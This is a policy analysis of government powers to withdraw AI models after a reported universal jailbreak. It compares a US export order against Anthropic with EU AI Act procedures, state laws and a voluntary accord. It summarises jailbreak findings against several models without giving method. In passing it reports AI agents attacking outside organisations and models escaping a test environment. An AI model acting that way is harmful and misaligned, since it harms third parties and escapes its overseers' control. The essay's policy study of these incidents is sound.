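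The government's best explanation for treating Anthropic more harshly is that its models were more dangerous. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure government computer systems during a joint exercise with US intelligence agencies (KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Officials who knew about such results had good reason to take a jailbreak of a closely related model seriously. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

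But the exercise tested Mythos, not what the jailbreak elicited from Fable 5. If weaker models could match Amazon's findings, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak didn't unlock the abilities that made Mythos unusual. Differences in capability may still explain why officials limited Sol but apparently not GPT-5.5. They explain the treatment of Astra less well, unless its safeguards were much better than Fable 5's.

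A comparison of safeguards further weakens the government's explanation. F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for both security and capability in August, and put Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells security products and, like FAR.AI, tested Fable 5 after the repair, but its ranking still makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were unusually poor.

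### Letters to one company, and too few testers

The form of the June order also made unequal treatment likely. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter put no obligation on OpenAI and couldn't have helped it tell whether its own models had the same problem. When officials act through letters like this, which company faces restrictions depends largely on whose jailbreak somebody happens to report.

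Company-specific letters let officials restrict one developer alone, but Lutnick could have sent them to other developers too. Rozenshtein cites a report that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The use of such letters therefore doesn't explain why officials restricted only one developer.

A shortage of testers is another possible reason. In late June, CAISI had to assess both Anthropic's repairs and a new OpenAI model. The government had also expanded its testing of unreleased models to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of Grok, according to Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. If OpenAI's experts had to stay in Washington for tests of one model family, testing every developer's models that thoroughly would take a lot of people.

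A lack of testers could excuse some delay in June but is a weaker excuse after July. By then, FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of under $300 each. Government testers could have tried those jailbreaks on dangerous cyber tasks without finding new ones. They may have done so privately and concluded that the models weren't capable enough to justify an order, but then the reason for not issuing one would be low risk rather than a lack of testers.

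### The Pentagon dispute

The most troubling possibility is that officials punished Anthropic over an earlier dispute. After Anthropic tried to limit how the military used its models, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier it considers a danger to its own systems. *License To Model* describes Anthropic as resisting use for "all lawful purposes", including fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California later called the government's record supporting the designation "slim".

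Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the export order against Anthropic. He wrote of his department's decision to throw the company out that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". But the Commerce Department issued the order, and there is no public evidence that Hegseth had any part in it.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic or at least kept the option open. Intelligence agencies tested Mythos with the company. The military's Cyber Command planned to use the strongest models regardless of politics, its chief AI officer told Sabin in *Future of Cybersecurity*. The complaint that led to the order also came from Amazon, which had invested billions in Anthropic and had little reason to help Hegseth punish it.

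Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI, a company they weren't fighting, which suggests that hostility toward Anthropic isn't the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, since officials made a request to OpenAI before launch but gave Anthropic an ultimatum and then a legal order. Officials attribute the difference to Anthropic's behaviour on 12 June, and one told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust.

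The two cases don't show whether hostility toward Anthropic explains the different treatment, because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked and Anthropic, by the government's account, didn't. If a company on good terms with the administration refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and received a letter like Lutnick's, the hostility explanation would look much weaker. On the present evidence, Amazon's report and Anthropic's response to it probably explain most of the order's timing, though the Pentagon dispute may well have made officials less patient with Anthropic's request for more time.

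### Models that an order can't withdraw

Kimi K2.7 cannot be withdrawn in the same way as a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because anyone can download Kimi's weights. If the developer deleted the official download, existing copies would still work, and their owners could share them or retrain the model to refuse less.

This is a problem even when the developer is American. In 2025, NBC News tested two downloadable OpenAI models, oss-20b and oss-120b, with 250 harmful requests and got explicit answers 97.2% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*. GPT-5, a hosted model, refused in all 20 of its tests, though with far fewer tests the results aren't strictly comparable. But OpenAI can add a classifier to GPT-5, and it can't add one to somebody else's copy of oss-120b.

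Kimi's developer is Chinese, which adds a legal obstacle. A US export order bars a company under American jurisdiction from sending something abroad, and Kimi is already abroad. The government could stop American cloud companies from offering it, but this would mostly take it away from Americans and leave foreign attackers with their copies.

It can therefore be reasonable to restrict Fable 5 but not Kimi, even if the two are equally dangerous, because an order against Kimi would have so little effect. But since Kimi is available, restricting Fable 5 helps only against attacks that need abilities Kimi lacks.

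That benefit may not last long. Control Plane, a newsletter, puts open models a "handful of months" behind the leading companies. F5 found that open models were catching up in capability while remaining less secure. To see how this affects the length of a cut-off, suppose it prevents harm worth b a month, costs legitimate users c a month, and an equally capable open model appears after L months. If the benefit then disappears but the cost continues, the net benefit after T months is

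b × min(T, L) − c × T

If b is $100 million, c is $60 million and L is four months (all invented values), a cut-off has a net benefit of $160 million after four months but a net harm of $20 million after seven. The government should therefore review a long cut-off whenever a strong open model comes out, even if the original jailbreak still works.

The calculation leaves out any flaws that defenders fix during the four months. Those fixes would preserve some of the benefit after the open model arrives.

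Cut-offs that only work on hosted models also give developers a reason to publish their weights, since nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Most companies that sell access to a hosted model would lose too much revenue by doing this. A developer with little revenue to protect might readily publish, although it could then no longer repair a jailbreak.

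## Laws that set a procedure for withdrawing a model

The Commerce Department used an export law to take Fable 5 away from its users. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials openly demand a model's withdrawal. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as Claude and ChatGPT's models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

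The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk.

### From a question to a recall

The European Commission can start by requesting documents. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

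If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation.

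The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work where confidentiality requires it. This would help prevent the developer from seeing the prompts that testers use on a repaired jailbreak. In May, before these powers began, the Commission still had no access to Mythos after several meetings with Anthropic, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

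The power to withdraw a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping proper documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

For a hosted model, withdrawal would roughly mean that the developer stops offering it, and a recall would roughly mean that the developer also switches it off for existing customers.

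Only the request to reduce a risk depends on the result of an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence to ask for a recall than to ask for a better classifier. A court probably wouldn't accept that reading, since EU law generally requires authorities to choose the mildest measure that works. But the article itself doesn't require the Commission to try a repair first, so people who describe these powers as a ladder are describing how they expect the Commission to behave.

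*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €60 billion could be fined up to €1.8 billion. The Commission can't switch off an American company's servers, so a determined developer could accept the fine and keep the model on sale.

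### What the developer can insist on

A developer facing such a request has rights that Anthropic lacked in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the clause that gives model developers the procedural rights in an older product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), adapted as necessary. Any order must state "the exact grounds on which it is based" and tell the company how to challenge it. Officials must first give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

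In June Anthropic got one afternoon and no written details of the security concern.

The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides would then at least know what counts as breaking the deal, which may not have been true of Anthropic's June commitments. The Commission can still reopen a fines case if the developer's commitments fail or the risk changes significantly.

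The developer gets further rights if the Commission wants to fine it. It has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and it can ask to see the Commission's file. Named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the documents without redactions, provided they don't share the contents with the developer. The United States could have used a similar arrangement in June to let somebody on Anthropic's side examine the evidence. The arrangement would have been less useful if the evidence came from spies, because the EU's version excludes confidential material and internal documents of the authorities.

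These rights to see the file begin only with the preliminary findings in a fines case. A developer that receives a withdrawal request is told the grounds and gets a hearing, but may have to respond without seeing the file.

The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU treaties, a company can also challenge other binding Commission decisions and ask the judges to suspend them while the case is pending. The Commission might argue that a "request" isn't binding and so can't be challenged in court, but the threat of a fine makes that a weak argument. American law gives the developer much less recourse, because the export-control statute blocks the usual route to judicial review.

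### The urgent route

Ten working days is a long time to wait if a universal jailbreak is on a public forum. The product-safety law allows officials to act before hearing the company when the matter is urgent. They must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly, but the law sets no deadline in days for the review.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market, before opening a case. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

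The second condition could be hard to meet. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and a jailbreak doesn't by itself prove that they failed to, since AISI has found one in every system it has tested. The Commission would need further evidence, such as weak safeguards for an unusually dangerous ability, or a known jailbreak that the developer didn't fix. It could therefore use its fastest power more easily against a careless developer than a careful one, even if the two jailbreaks are equally dangerous. An ordinary request to reduce a risk doesn't require an infringement.

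A developer might also dispute whether the interim power is valid. The Commission adopted the July regulation under two clauses of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fines. Neither clause mentions interim bans. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only describes how to do so quickly. As in the dispute over the June order, a company would be arguing that officials had interpreted a limited power too broadly, but this time it could make that argument in court.

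### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission hasn't publicly used its power to withdraw a model. Its first formal step was a set of information requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's firm represents developers in these proceedings, so his date is more likely to be right. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

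The Commission's tone sharpened after AI agents attacked outside organisations in the summer. On 11 September, a spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and the Euronews article also questions whether it covers models that escape from a test environment.

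A jailbreak like Amazon's would avoid most of that doubt, because Fable 5 was on sale to the public when the researchers broke its safeguards. The Commission would still have to show that the danger was large enough, which would be hard if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is right.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by 24 November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to go further, moving through evaluations to market removal and fines. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

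The European Commission's caution is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal compliance talks "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where talks aren't enough. That approach suits a developer with poor paperwork, but it is untested on a dangerous jailbreak that has just been published.

### American state laws

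California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither expressly lets an official order a model off the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including their safeguards, and to follow what they publish. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require an audit. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

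New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws would have done little about the June jailbreak. California's definition of an incident mostly requires that harm has already happened, so a researcher's report of a new technique probably wouldn't count. But California can still penalise a developer for breaking its own policy if it publishes a promise to fix jailbreaks quickly and then leaves one open for months.

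A state that wanted the power to withdraw models would also face opposition from the federal government. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and linked some federal funding to states' compliance with national AI policy. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a law that let a state shut down a model nationwide would be an obvious target.

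### Proposals in Washington, and the September accord

At least one bill in Congress would keep some models off the market. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model unless it took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The ban depends on whether the developer takes part, not on how the model performs, so a developer that cooperated fully would have complied even if someone jailbroke its model soon after release. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

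Senator Hassan, who requested the GAO's covert tests, wants Congress to "quickly take up and pass legislation" on AI safety, according to MeriTalk. She plans an early hearing and has raised the idea of mandatory testing before release, which could catch weak safeguards before anyone depends on a model. Such testing wouldn't replace a power to withdraw models, since Amazon's researchers got past safeguards that officials had helped test before launch.

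Hassan's party will control both chambers in the new Congress, but a bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The administration hasn't ruled out new rules. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House in July that he expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases. These rules could draw on Amodei's proposal, described earlier, for a power to block unsafe models.

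For now, the administration relies on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it isn't legally enforceable. If an auditor warned a board that a model's safeguards were failing, the board could withdraw the model, but the accord gave the government no power to order a withdrawal.

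### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Hearing and appeal | Lesser measure first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU withdrawal request | European Commission | Exact grounds, usually after an evaluation | Weeks, with at least 10 working days for the hearing | Hearing beforehand, then the EU courts | Not expressly, though general EU law favours the mildest measure that works |
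| EU interim measure | European Commission | An apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage | Possibly days | Hearing probably afterwards, then the EU courts | Not expressly |
| US is-informed letter | Commerce Department | An official finding of risk, which the June letter didn't explain | Same day | No hearing, and very limited court review | No |
| California and New York laws | No official has an express withdrawal power | – | – | – | – |
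| White House accord | The company itself | Possibly an auditor's findings | Up to the company | None needed | Up to the company |

### One jailbreak under both systems

The hypothetical universal jailbreak from the discussion of cut-offs is a paragraph, posted online, that makes a hosted American model carry out complete attacks on company networks. In this example, officials in Washington and Brussels both hear of it on a Monday morning.

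The Commerce Department could send a letter that afternoon, and users could lose access the same evening, as they did in June. The department wouldn't have to test the paragraph or show the developer anything.

The Commission's ordinary procedure would take much longer. If the Commission allowed a week for questions, a week to arrange access, two weeks for an evaluation and ten working days for the hearing, the total would be six weeks. The AI Office also has to consult the Board, whose next meeting Uuk expects in early March, though officials could presumably consult it in writing. Anthropic's repair took less than three weeks in June, so the developer might well fix the jailbreak before this procedure ended.

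The urgent route is the fairer comparison. Testers could try the jailbreak paragraph on a few dozen harmful requests within a day. Showing an apparent infringement would take longer, unless the developer had ignored an earlier warning. It seems possible to complete the urgent route in three days, though the Commission has never publicly used it.

The earlier example also has invented figures for the harm and cost. Without action, the jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage over the two weeks the repair takes, and a full cut-off would cost $300 million over the same period. Suppose the damage and the cost are both spread evenly over the two weeks, a report that turns out to be false means no damage at all, and a three-day test always gives the right answer. Officials could then follow one of three policies:

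| Policy | Net benefit if the report is 20% likely to be true | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at once, with no review for two weeks | −$100m | $200m | $600m |
| Test for three days, then cut off if the report is true | $110m | $275m | $495m |
| Cut off at once, test for three days, restore access if the report is false | $89m | $318m | $624m |

Cutting off access at once and testing straight afterwards is always better than cutting it off without a review, because a mistaken cutoff lasts three days instead of two weeks. It is also better than waiting for the test if the report is at least 30% likely to be true. Without a review, cutting off access at once would be better than waiting only if officials were at least about 67% sure the report was true.

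A quick review therefore benefits the government as well as the developer, because it lets the government act earlier on weaker evidence. The EU's rules for urgent cases come closest to this policy, since the hearing and review can follow the order, and a fixed deadline would bring them closer still. The June letter had no end date and resembled the policy without a review.

The result depends on a fast and reliable test. If testing took ten days, letting officials act first would lose most of its advantage over having no review. The table also leaves out less restrictive measures, such as limiting access to verified users, which did better than a full cut-off in the earlier example.

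The EU's order would cover only the European market, though, so someone in Brazil could still use the jailbroken model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The American letter led Anthropic to switch the models off everywhere. A developer that received a European order would have less reason to do that, because a user's location is much easier to check than their citizenship.
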